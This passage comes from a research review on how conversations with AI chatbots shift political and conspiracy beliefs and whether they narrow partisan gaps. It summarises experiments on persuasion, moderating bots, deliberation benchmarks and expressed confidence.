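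The debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale in both experiments, compared with the debate about pets. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by about 6 points. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the bot wrongly claimed that he had not been murdered.

Republicans started with stronger conspiracy beliefs than Democrats, and Costello and colleagues found no reliable sign that the conversation affected one party more than the other. Both parties seem to have shifted by similar amounts. If everyone's belief in a conspiracy theory drops by 7 points, beliefs become more accurate (assuming the theories are false), but the partisan gap stays about the same.

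It is less clear whether people with stronger initial beliefs changed their minds more. In the Kirk experiment, each extra 10 points of initial belief went with an extra drop of about 1.5 points. In the weighted-averaging model, that corresponds to a trust weight of roughly 0.15, which would slowly bring believers' views closer together. The Trump experiment showed no such pattern, and both estimates have wide margins of error.

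These experiments also come closest to testing an AI that expresses uncertainty. Little was known about Trump's attacker, so the bot resorted to urging caution, and it emphasized the unknowns more often than bots had in conversations about older conspiracy theories. Users' belief in their theories still fell. However, the experiments did not randomly vary how much caution the bot expressed, and the bot cast doubt on the user's theory rather than giving probabilities for its own claims.

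The later effects were weaker. Two months after the first experiment, a second man was charged with trying to assassinate Trump. Among believers who returned for a follow-up, those who had talked to the debunking bot had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about it. But the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting a few weeks later. They seemed to lower belief in other popular conspiracy theories by about 3 points, but the drop was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had come back. Both follow-ups measured different beliefs from the ones the bot had challenged, so they can't show how long the original 7-point drop lasted.

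### More facts, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Across three studies, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Each model was instructed to persuade the person of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about 9 points toward that position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

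People who initially disagreed with the position moved further, by about 15 points. This is the opposite of backfire, and weighted averaging predicts it because they had further to go. People who began on opposite sides therefore ended up closer together when they heard the same case. In real life they might hear different cases, and the issues were mostly policy questions, which mix facts with values.

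A month after the first study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. The effect faded more than the change in conspiracy beliefs did, perhaps because people keep hearing arguments about policy in everyday life.

The researchers also varied how the models argued. Telling a model to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims the model made, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

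But models that made more claims also made more false ones. As Rand, who also worked on this study, says in Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, "you eventually are going to run out of good ones." When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a bot with every feature set for maximum persuasion would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them (six or seven) inaccurate. The average bot made between five and six, 16% of them (about one) inaccurate.

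The false claims don't seem to make the bots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. An honest assistant may therefore lose little persuasiveness by leaving falsehoods out, though it will sometimes have less to say. An assistant that answers "70%" and explains why it might be wrong gives people reasons on both sides. If these bots persuaded people by giving one-sided evidence, that assistant would probably persuade them less.

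The evidence is less clear on whether conversation itself matters. In the British experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive and personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

Newer models can persuade people better than experts can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues and had paid time to prepare.

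Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Some of them would have switched without persuasion, since people near the middle of a scale often answer a little differently the second time. But that can't explain why more people switched after talking to an AI than after talking to a human, and this difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that people dig in when a machine contradicts them.

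Here too, the amount of information seems to matter most. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

### Elections

Political loyalty might be harder to shift than opinions on policy. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this with experiments before national elections in three countries, reported in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). According to Smithsonian magazine, about 2,300 Americans rated their support for Trump or Kamala Harris a few months before the 2024 election, then chatted for about six minutes with a bot randomly assigned to argue for one of them.

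Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris bot moved almost 4 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump bot moved a little over 2 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged about 10 points. American voters may have moved less because they had probably already heard most of the arguments about these two candidates.

People whose bot agreed with them became more committed, so whether bots narrow or widen the gap depends on who talks to which one. The two camps would have moved about 6 points closer together if every American in the experiment had talked to the opposing candidate's bot, but they would have moved apart if everyone had picked a bot that agreed with them. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so they may have been more guarded than ordinary users.

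### When the bot has no side to argue

Most people who ask a chatbot about the minimum wage want information, and the chatbot hasn't been instructed to persuade them. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, studied a situation closer to this. In their main trial, 1,147 people in the UK used either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine to research climate change, immigration, criminal justice or COVID-19 policy. Before and after, they rated how much they agreed with a set of true and false statements.

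Chatbot users and search engine users both came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by almost the same amount. The chatbot users finished slightly sooner. Researching a topic also moved people toward progressive views on average, as much with search engines as with chatbots, so political bias in the chatbots can't easily explain the shift.

In further trials with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to be sycophantic or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference. This seems to conflict with the large effects in the persuasion experiments, but the bot assigned a side argued for the truth in some conversations and against it in others, so shifts toward and away from the truth could have cancelled out in the average. A sycophantic bot could also have pushed opposing sides further apart without changing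 the average.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models pass on their own political leanings. To measure those leanings, they had 43 models answer survey questions and vote on past bills and court cases. Then 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a three-minute chat with a model or to no chat. They told some models to argue for one side. The others were the most liberal or most conservative models on that topic, and the researchers told them only to stay on the subject and behave naturally.

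The models with a side to argue were persuasive, and their effect was 10.6 percentage points larger than that of the others. The naturally behaving models had no detectable effect. The estimate was −0.2 points, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. A model instructed to present both sides made no detectable difference either.

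One likely reason is that a model's leanings show less in conversation than in a survey that forces it to choose. When Aldahoul and colleagues gave real users' political questions to several models, a panel of AI judges rated 64% to 81% of each model's answers neutral.

The experiment could also have missed some changes of opinion. Participants gave only one answer per topic, support or oppose, after the chat. A supporter whose confidence fell from 90% to 60% would still have answered "support", even though graded estimates are meant to produce that kind of change. The average would also have stayed the same if liberals and conservatives had both moved toward the middle.

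### Uneven resistance

People can also resist an AI by not changing their opinions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two little-known events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read text from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o with its default framing, a liberal framing or a conservative framing. All were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

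The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by almost the same amount, about 0.2 points in the liberal direction compared with Wikipedia. The conservative summaries moved conservatives 0.17 points in the conservative direction but had no reliable effect on moderates or liberals, and there was strong evidence that liberals did not move. Neither set of summaries backfired with any group, but the conservative ones widened the gap between conservatives and liberals.

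Shu and colleagues suggest that the model may have written better liberal summaries because these fit its leanings, in which case liberal readers may not have been more stubborn than conservative ones. An experiment with equally persuasive texts on both sides could distinguish between these explanations.

The default summaries also made opinions slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did, by 0.1 points overall. This differs from the result for naturally behaving models on guns and taxes, possibly because the topics differed in familiarity. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have shown no effect, because people already have firm opinions about them. The averaging model predicts the same thing. How firm people's opinions are also varies across contested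 empirical questions. For example, many people have a firm view on whether minimum wages reduce employment, but few have one on how the effect differs between restaurants and factories.

Party loyalty may matter too. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people's views moved about 6 percentage points less when a model argued against their own party's side. They had predicted no difference, and their pilot study had suggested the opposite, so they want to see the result repeated before anyone relies on it.

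Some people leave the conversation. In the experiment on the attempt to assassinate Trump, 32 people quit during or after the debunking conversation, compared with 3 in the pet debate, which had about half as many participants. Costello and colleagues counted everyone who quit as unchanged, so the dropouts can't have inflated the main result. But outside an experiment, where nobody pays people to stay, far more might leave or never start.

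Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, describe resistance to the bot, drawing on an analysis of transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiment. Resistance was central for the people most invested in their theory. Many of the objections were about the bot rather than its evidence. One participant told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another said it took anything in writing as the truth.

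These participants gave the bot's evidence no weight because they had a theory about why it would say what it said. More facts from the same bot wouldn't necessarily change their minds. Wardle and colleagues argue that average changes in survey answers hide such differences, and that before the conversation starts, researchers should ask people what they think an AI is and whose interests it serves.

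## Do conversations with AI narrow the gap between opposed groups?

A chatbot can change many people's views without bringing opposed groups closer together. In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers measured how far individuals' views moved. In a smaller number, they also measured the distance between groups or how far people stood from the middle, and those results depend heavily on the bot's instructions. Bots instructed to moderate people's views or argue against them have brought the two sides somewhat closer. In the one large experiment with ordinary assistants, the two sides stayed as far apart as before. None of these researchers tested the effect of a stated probability, though one pair of experiments randomly assigned some people to bots that hedged as part of a gentler manner.

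### Bots with instructions to moderate

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tried to build a chatbot that depolarizes people. In the first trial, in December 2024, 811 Americans rated how much the US should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). They then had six minutes to talk with GPT-4o. In the treatment group, Walter instructed the model to move each person toward 4 ("keep the current level of support") and gave it one set of fact-checked arguments for people who wanted less support and another for people who wanted more.

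People who talked to this bot ended up 0.39 points closer to 4 than a control group did. Walter describes this as a reduction in polarization of about 20 percentage points, but the scale isn't in percentages, so he presumably means a fifth of the starting distance. That would fit an average start about 2 points from the middle. The gap between liberals and conservatives narrowed by 15% among people who talked to the bot, from 1.86 points to 1.58, and didn't change in the control group. Most people in both groups gave the same answer before and after, so the average change came from larger moves by a minority.

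About a month later, Walter surveyed the same people under a different account name, with a redesigned questionnaire, so they wouldn't connect it with the experiment. Seventy percent took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. This makes it less likely that people had moderated their answers just to please the experimenter. However, the bot had no detectable effect on how warmly people felt toward those who disagreed with them.

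The control bot, which Walter calls neutral, was instructed to make people feel validated and leave with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance". If some people would have drifted toward the middle anyway, this bot may have stopped them, and part of the 0.39 points would then be due to its effect. The bot doesn't seem to have pushed the camps further apart, since the gap in the control group stayed the same. Its instructions to raise confidence could also explain why people in the treatment group were slightly less certain of their opinions afterward than people in the control group.

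Walter also defined the midpoint as the unpolarized position, reasoning that people agree depolarization is worthwhile but disagree about any particular target. In this trial, the midpoint meant continuing existing US policy, which is a substantive choice. A bot that steers everyone toward a fixed point between two camps will narrow the gap if it persuades people on both sides. On a factual question, an assistant that did this would steer people toward 50% confidence whatever the evidence showed.

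Walter's second trial, in August 2025, compared the bot with older methods. The trial had 838 participants and a new topic, whether the US should admit fewer immigrants. One group talked to a moderating bot. Another talked to a person from the other side of the issue, who could earn $1 by changing the participant's mind. A third group only read the list of arguments that Walter had given to the bot and the human persuaders.

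Walter reports that all three methods reduced polarization by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant differences between them. The plain text produced the largest reduction, and the change in the group with human persuaders was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.143). People enjoyed the bot most, but enjoyment didn't predict who moved once Walter controlled for learning and trust. People who said they had learned something new moved more. In the AI chats, each extra argument was associated with about 0.1 points less movement toward the middle. Walter suggests that the extra arguments contained little new information, but the bot may also have argued longer with people who resisted.

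This trial had no untreated group. Walter compared people's answers with their own earlier answers, which leaves room for *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Both trials also left out everyone who started at the midpoint, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the midpoint is 4, and 100 people usually answer 4 while another 100 usually answer 5, but each has a one-in-ten chance of picking the other number on any given day. On the first day, 100 people answer 5, of whom 90 usually answer 5 and 10 usually answer 4. The researcher keeps only these 100. On the second day, 82 of them answer 5 and 18 answer 4. Their average distance from the midpoint has fallen by 18%, though nobody has changed their mind.

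Real participants started further from the midpoint, so their drift would probably be smaller. The persuaders' ratings give a rough idea of its size. All 275 persuaders held views away from the midpoint, and nobody was instructed to make them more moderate, yet their average distance from it fell from 1.87 points to 1.75. That is a fall of about 6%, more than half of the reduction Walter reports for the people they were trying to persuade. Reading the arguments and talking to an opponent may explain part of the fall. But if much of the change in all three groups was drift, the three methods would look equally good for a reason unrelated to persuasion.

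The first trial is more convincing because drift should affect the treatment and control groups alike, unless the validating bot suppressed it.

### Bots with instructions to disagree

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, used a cleaner control group. In two experiments in early 2025, 1,035 Americans rated their views on aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy on 11-point scales. Most of them then chatted with GPT-4o-mini, which argued against their position on the issue where they had given their most extreme answer. The control group chatted with a bot about firefighters.

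Hruschka and Appel also varied the bot's manner. One version was blunt, while others showed *conversational receptiveness*, which involves acknowledging the other person's view, avoiding flat contradiction and hedging one's own claims. Some of the receptive bots also practiced active listening by asking questions. The comparison is relevant to graded confidence because the receptive bots hedged, although their hedges did not have to match their real chance of error.

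Across both experiments, people who argued with the receptive bot moved toward the middle by 0.27 standard deviations more than the control group, and those who argued with the blunt bot moved by 0.28 more. The bot's manner therefore made no detectable difference to how far people moved. The first experiment alone found no significant effect on positions, so the pooled result depends a good deal on the second.

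The receptive, listening bot did leave people feeling warmer toward those who disagreed with them than the blunt bot did, by 0.55 standard deviations on one measure and 0.31 on another, and more willing to talk to such a person in future. An assistant that hedges and listens may therefore reduce affective polarization without bringing people any closer on the issue than a blunt one would. These experiments can't separate the effect of the hedging from that of the questions and acknowledgments.

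The control group's chat about firefighters matters because choosing each person's most extreme issue almost guarantees some regression to the mean. In the second experiment, participants as a whole went from 4.05 points away from the midpoint to 3.42. A rough calculation from the reported effect sizes suggests that the control group moved about 0.4 points inward without hearing any political arguments. That is about a tenth of the starting distance, similar to the whole reduction in Walter's second trial. The drift should be larger here than in Walter's trial because of how Hruschka and Appel chose the issues, but the comparison shows how easily a study without a control group can overstate an effect.

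Even the cleaner result comes from an unusual kind of conversation, in which the bot gave liberals counterarguments to liberal views and conservatives counterarguments to conservative ones, so it pushed both groups toward the center by design. Hruschka and Appel add that moderation isn't always a worthwhile goal. If one side's position is racist, for example, they see no value in persuading everyone to meet it halfway.

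### A bot with a party

People from opposing parties usually disagree, so it is hard to know whether they react to the other person's party or to the disagreement. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans chose an issue, described their position and exchanged up to four rounds of messages with GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned the bot to present itself as a member of the participant's own party or the other one and, independently, to agree or disagree with the participant.

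Compared with a bot from the participant's own party that agreed with them, a bot from the other party that agreed with them reduced affective polarization by 5.3 points, about 11% of its starting level, mostly because participants felt warmer toward the other party. A bot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly because they felt cooler toward their own side. Both results count as depolarization, though few people would consider them equally good.

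Participants also came to see the parties as closer together on the issue, by 9.6 points after talking to an agreeing opponent and 4.6 points after talking to a disagreeing ally. Their own positions showed no such change, and as far as Kim and colleagues could tell, the actual distance between the parties stayed the same. The change in perception can be useful, since people often exaggerate how far apart the parties are, but it isn't a reduction in issue polarization.

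When 1,627 participants answered again at least four weeks later, all but one of the differences between the groups had disappeared. People who had talked to a disagreeing ally still saw their party as further from their own view.

These results apply only indirectly to ordinary assistants, which don't usually introduce themselves as Democrats or Republicans. But they suggest that an answer can change how people see the other side if it comes from a source they expected to say something else.

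### Ordinary assistants as discussion partners

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) came closest to testing the assistants people actually use. They wanted a way to judge whether an AI's influence is good without first deciding which political views are right. They used *deliberative polling* as their standard, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. Then they survey the participants again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that if an AI changes opinions the way this process does, its influence is probably legitimate.

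The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes, benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how AI chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked about travel.

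In the political conversations, the model's only hidden instruction was not to reveal its name or company. Participants received an editable opening message that asked the model to be a discussion partner while they explored their own views. The conversations lasted 10 minutes on average, about as long as in many persuasion experiments, but nobody told the model to persuade participants toward a particular view.

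About 44% of the people who discussed politics said the conversation had changed their views. When Hewitt and colleagues averaged the changes for each proposal, those that gained support in the conversations tended to be the ones that had gained support in the polls. This held for both the US political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). They found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, although participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

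Polarization did not follow the polls. On a scale from 0 to 10, the changes were:

| | Deliberative polls | Conversations with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | −0.13 | +0.11 on US politics, +0.10 on chatbots |
| Partisan gap | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of answers rose by 0.1 on an 11-point scale after the conversation. This small rise was statistically significant, but it was not significantly larger than in the control group, which talked about travel (p = 0.07). The conversations may have spread opinions out a little, or the cause may be something that would also affect the control group.

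The partisan gap matters more for this question. It changed by +0.03 (p = 0.71), which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.16 points either way. That would rule out a reduction as large as the one in the polls, but not a small one. Hewitt and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, but they had no obvious reason to choose one that made the models look worse.

These results are consistent with each other if both parties moved in the same direction by similar amounts, a pattern Coppock calls parallel updating. Hewitt and colleagues found that the changes still resembled those in the polls when they grouped participants by party or by initial opinion.

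Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the polls reduced the gap when the AI didn't because chatbots may be more sycophantic than people with opposing political views, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that people moderate their views partly because they have met their opponents. The polls also gave everyone the same briefing materials, whereas users could steer their conversations with the AI in any direction.

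The experiment has an important limitation as evidence about factual disagreements, because participants rated how strongly they supported proposals. These were mostly policies such as a wealth tax or ranked-choice voting, and half of the topics concerned chatbots. Two people who agreed about a policy's likely effects could still give very different ratings, so a model could in principle have brought participants' factual beliefs much closer without narrowing the gap in their support.

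### Political comments after ChatGPT

People also use AI to write political arguments for others to read. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analyzed millions of comments posted on Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They scored each comment's political slant by comparing its words and phrases with those in congressional speeches.

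After the release, liberal users' comments on the forum became more liberal and conservative users' became more conservative. The average change was large enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. At the same time, comments became much less toxic and hostile.

Wang and colleagues traced the division to comments that showed signs of AI assistance, which were more likely than other comments to echo the political stance of the post they replied to. This echoing made replies more partisan between users on the same side and softened disagreement between users on opposite sides. The first effect was stronger, so polarization increased overall. The increase was concentrated among people who rarely commented, whose writing also showed the clearest signs of AI help. Tone improved more broadly, even in comments that people seemed to have written themselves.

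Because the study wasn't a randomized experiment, other events could explain its results. ChatGPT was released only weeks after the 2022 midterm elections, though several tests in the study make the elections an unlikely explanation. The researchers also couldn't know for certain which comments were written with AI. Their measure might partly reflect style. If ChatGPT writes more like a member of Congress than a typical Reddit user does, the same opinion could score as more partisan after ChatGPT has polished it. The study measured what people posted, which may differ from what they believed.

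### The claim that AI moderates public opinion

Several writers have argued that AI will undo some of the division they blame on social media. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times made the best-known version of this argument in March 2026. According to MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?*, he used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, to argue that social media amplifies fringe views while AI systems often nudge people back toward the center. The analysis relied on simulated users.

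The philosopher Dan Williams explains the difference by arguing that social media gave ordinary people more influence at the expense of experts, whereas large language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Hvylya reports that Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to gather facts and explain them to citizens and policymakers.

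In *Pro-social media*, Matthews sorts communication technologies into "diverging" ones, which split a population's sense of reality, and "converging" ones, which bring it together. The printing press was diverging because it let readers compare texts and notice contradictions. American network television was converging because, in the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinnertime showed one of three evening newscasts, which all relied on similar official sources.

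Matthews thinks chatbots are more like network television, because companies train them on similar data and they give roughly the same answer to everyone who asks a question without much context. For example, after an immigration agent killed a driver in Minneapolis, users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether the driver had been trying to run the agent over. Grok said she hadn't, which displeased many of the conservatives in the discussion. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

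Kotran adds that AI companies have a commercial reason to provide accurate answers. Their most important customers are businesses, and lawyers or bankers need accuracy more than entertainment. Social media companies earn more when people keep scrolling, so they have less reason to care whether posts are true.

A response to Burn-Murdoch published in UnHerd (2026) describes simulated users as an unproven research method. It also objects that the argument ignores sycophancy, since models that tell people what they want to hear would not necessarily bring them together. Matthews also takes sycophancy seriously, but suspects that severe cases mostly involve a minority of users in very long conversations.

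Sources also disagree about how similar chatbots are. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) covers an analysis in which six chatbots handled political questions very differently, some with clearer partisan slants than others. Hewitt and colleagues, by contrast, found that the six models they tested changed people's views in very similar ways. Both findings could be right, because the analysis examined what chatbots say, the experiment measured how listeners respond, and the sets of models differed. If people begin to choose a chatbot for its politics, as many now choose a cable channel, the comparison with network television will no longer hold.

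Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, cites a study in the Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication in which people who talked to chatbots about politics moderated their views. This appears to be Hruschka and Appel's study, which that journal accepted. But Hruschka and Appel instructed their chatbots to argue against each user, so the result doesn't show that ordinary chatbots moderate people's views.

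### The worry about uniform opinion

If AI did bring opposed groups to agree, they might agree on a mistaken view. Mihm warns of a new kind of groupthink, because models favor conventional wisdom over minority views. Matthews cites the age of network television, when the networks gave Americans a shared but slanted picture of the world. In 1961, CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South.

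This worry also has a statistical version, in which consulting the same assistant can make each person more accurate but the group's average less accurate. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of some event, and their errors are independent and typically about 20 points. The average of their estimates will typically be off by only 2 points, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Then they all consult the same assistant, whose answer is off by 10 points, and give it a trust weight of 0.3. Each person's typical error falls from 20 points to about 14. But their estimates now share a 3-point error, which averaging can't cancel out, so the average is typically off by a little over 3 points.

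In real groups, people's errors are already correlated. Members of a party often make the same mistakes, and an assistant that corrected those mistakes would also improve the average. The danger is greatest where people disagree for many different reasons and the assistant replaces all those reasons with one.

Graded confidence could help somewhat, though it doesn't restore the lost variety. When an assistant gives an answer 70% confidence instead of a flat verdict, users can see that the other answer is still a serious possibility, and someone may be more likely to investigate it.

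### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement:

| Experiment | The AI's instructions | Whose views it measured | Effect on positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, first trial | Move each user to the midpoint | People away from the midpoint | Partisan gap down 15% |
| Hruschka and Appel | Argue against each user | Everyone, on their most extreme issue | Less extreme than the control group |
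| Kim and colleagues | Take a party and a side | Democrats and Republicans | No detectable change |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Don't reveal your name or company | Everyone, on an assigned topic | Partisan gap unchanged |

Whether the gap narrows probably depends most on the AI's instructions. An AI told to argue against each user's view pushes the two groups toward each other, while one told to give everyone the same information may move both groups in the same direction and leave the gap unchanged.

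The measured effect also depends on who took part. People who start at the midpoint can only move away from it. If a conversation leads some of them to form an opinion, the overall spread of opinions tends to rise. Hewitt and colleagues included these people and Walter excluded them, so the same conversations could have looked more polarizing in Hewitt's design than in Walter's.

The Reddit results concern a different use of AI, which is helping people write replies. People who want that help have usually chosen a side and want it expressed well, whereas someone who asks an AI whether minimum wages reduce employment may not have decided yet. Getting help with replies could widen divisions online while asking questions narrows them in private, and both uses could become more common at the same time.

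AI may also do little to narrow or widen the gap across a whole population. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, because most people see little political news and lasting changes in public opinion are hard to produce. In follow-ups so far, Walter's bot still had an effect after a month, but almost all the effects Kim and colleagues found had faded.

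The unchanged partisan gap is somewhat surprising. If Democrats and Republicans had both averaged their views with the same answer, and trusted it equally, the gap should have shrunk. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposite leanings moved closer together after talking to a chatbot, but mostly on personal and economic choices, where party loyalty matters less. In the political conversations, users may have trusted the assistant unequally or steered it toward different answers, or it may never have given them an answer to average. An assistant that helps people explore their own views on a wealth tax can raise a dozen good considerations without stating a position, leaving each user to decide which ones count.

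## How do users' beliefs move when an AI says how sure it is?

In most experiments on AI and polarization, the chatbot argued for a position or helped people explore their own. In a smaller set, researchers came closer to testing graded confidence by changing how sure the AI sounded while keeping its answer the same. People generally follow an answer less when the AI says it is unsure, but an emphatic answer isn't always more convincing than a plain one. Nearly all of these experiments used questions that don't divide political groups, and the AI usually expressed its confidence in words instead of percentages.

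### Unsure, plain and emphatic answers

The most detailed evidence comes from Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. They had 304 Americans each judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. The factual claims had clear answers, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and the opinions came from Reddit posts. Participants rated each one on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100% (certainly true, or completely agree). They couldn't choose 50%, so they had to lean one way. Then they read an AI's response and set the slider again.

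Some responses gave one source and one fact, while others gave at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. Each also came in one of three tones:

- Low confidence: hedges such as "I'm not sure" or "It is not clear."
- Medium confidence: a plain statement, with neither hedges nor emphasis.
- High confidence: phrases such as "Undoubtedly" or "I can confidently say."

The AI always gave the correct answer on the factual claims, though participants didn't know this. On the opinions, it supported the participant's view half the time and opposed it half the time.

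Wu and colleagues measured two things. *Belief shift* is how many points a person moves toward the AI's side of the question, with a minus sign if they move the other way. *Belief switch* is whether the person crosses the midpoint and changes sides. For example:

| The AI's answer | Before | After | Belief shift | Belief switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 30% | 45% | +15 | No |
| True | 30% | 60% | +30 | Yes |
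| False | 30% | 20% | +10 | No |
| True | 90% | 80% | −10 | No |

Hedged answers moved people least and plain statements moved them most:

| | Low confidence | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief shift (points) | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Answers after which people moved away from the AI's side | 22.7% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| How much people said the AI influenced them (0–100) | 56.7 | 63.1 | 61.9 |

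Plain and emphatic answers both produced significantly larger belief shifts than hedged ones. The difference between plain and emphatic answers is less certain, at about twice its standard error by a rough calculation from the reported estimates. Compared with hedged answers, plain answers also roughly doubled the odds that a person would change sides, while emphatic answers had no reliable effect on those odds. The results only partly support Wu and colleagues' prediction that more confidence would always mean more influence.

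An earlier experiment by Xu, Song and Lee (2025) also found that the middle level worked best. Participants played the word-guessing game Codenames with help from an AI that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty, and medium uncertainty led to the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance. People didn't respond best to the most confident wording in either study, but the middle level expressed some doubt in this one and none in Wu's.

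Adding detail increased an answer's influence almost as much as removing the hedge. Wu and colleagues print the same average shift, 11.6 points, for both levels of detail, presumably by mistake. But in their statistical model, extra detail adds 3.7 points to the shift for hedged answers, and replacing a hedge with a plain statement adds 5.8 points for answers with little detail. A hedged answer with several facts and sources should therefore move people only about 2 points less than a plain answer with one. This is encouraging for assistants that give reasons along with a probability, since the reasons could make up for much of the influence lost by expressing doubt.

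### Moving away from the AI

Each participant saw eight answers at each level of confidence, or 2,432 answers per level. By the paper's counts, people moved away from the AI's side after 553 hedged answers (22.7%), 429 plain ones (17.6%) and 425 emphatic ones (17.5%). The paper's text instead gives a rate of 45.1% for emphatic answers. It also says that medium confidence made such movement more likely, but the counts show the opposite.

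Wu and colleagues suggest that expressing uncertainty erodes trust and leads people to reject the answer, a backfire effect that would weaken the case for graded confidence. But their belief shift measure tracks movement toward the AI's side of the question, not toward its level of confidence. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a claim is true, and the AI says it thinks so too but isn't sure. If the person takes this to mean about 65% and gives it a trust weight of 0.4, they end up at 80%. They have moved toward the AI's estimate, but Wu's measure records a shift of −10 and counts it as movement against the AI.

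The extra five percentage points of movement away after hedged answers could mean that people distrusted the AI, or that they adopted its doubt. If the AI stated its confidence as a number, researchers could tell these apart by seeing whether people moved toward the number or past it.

Participants also misidentified which side the AI had taken in about 10% of cases. When they did, they moved away from its actual side 75% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. These mistakes account for almost 40% of movements away, but they don't explain the difference between tones, because participants misread hedged, plain and emphatic answers about equally often.

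### People who agreed and people who disagreed

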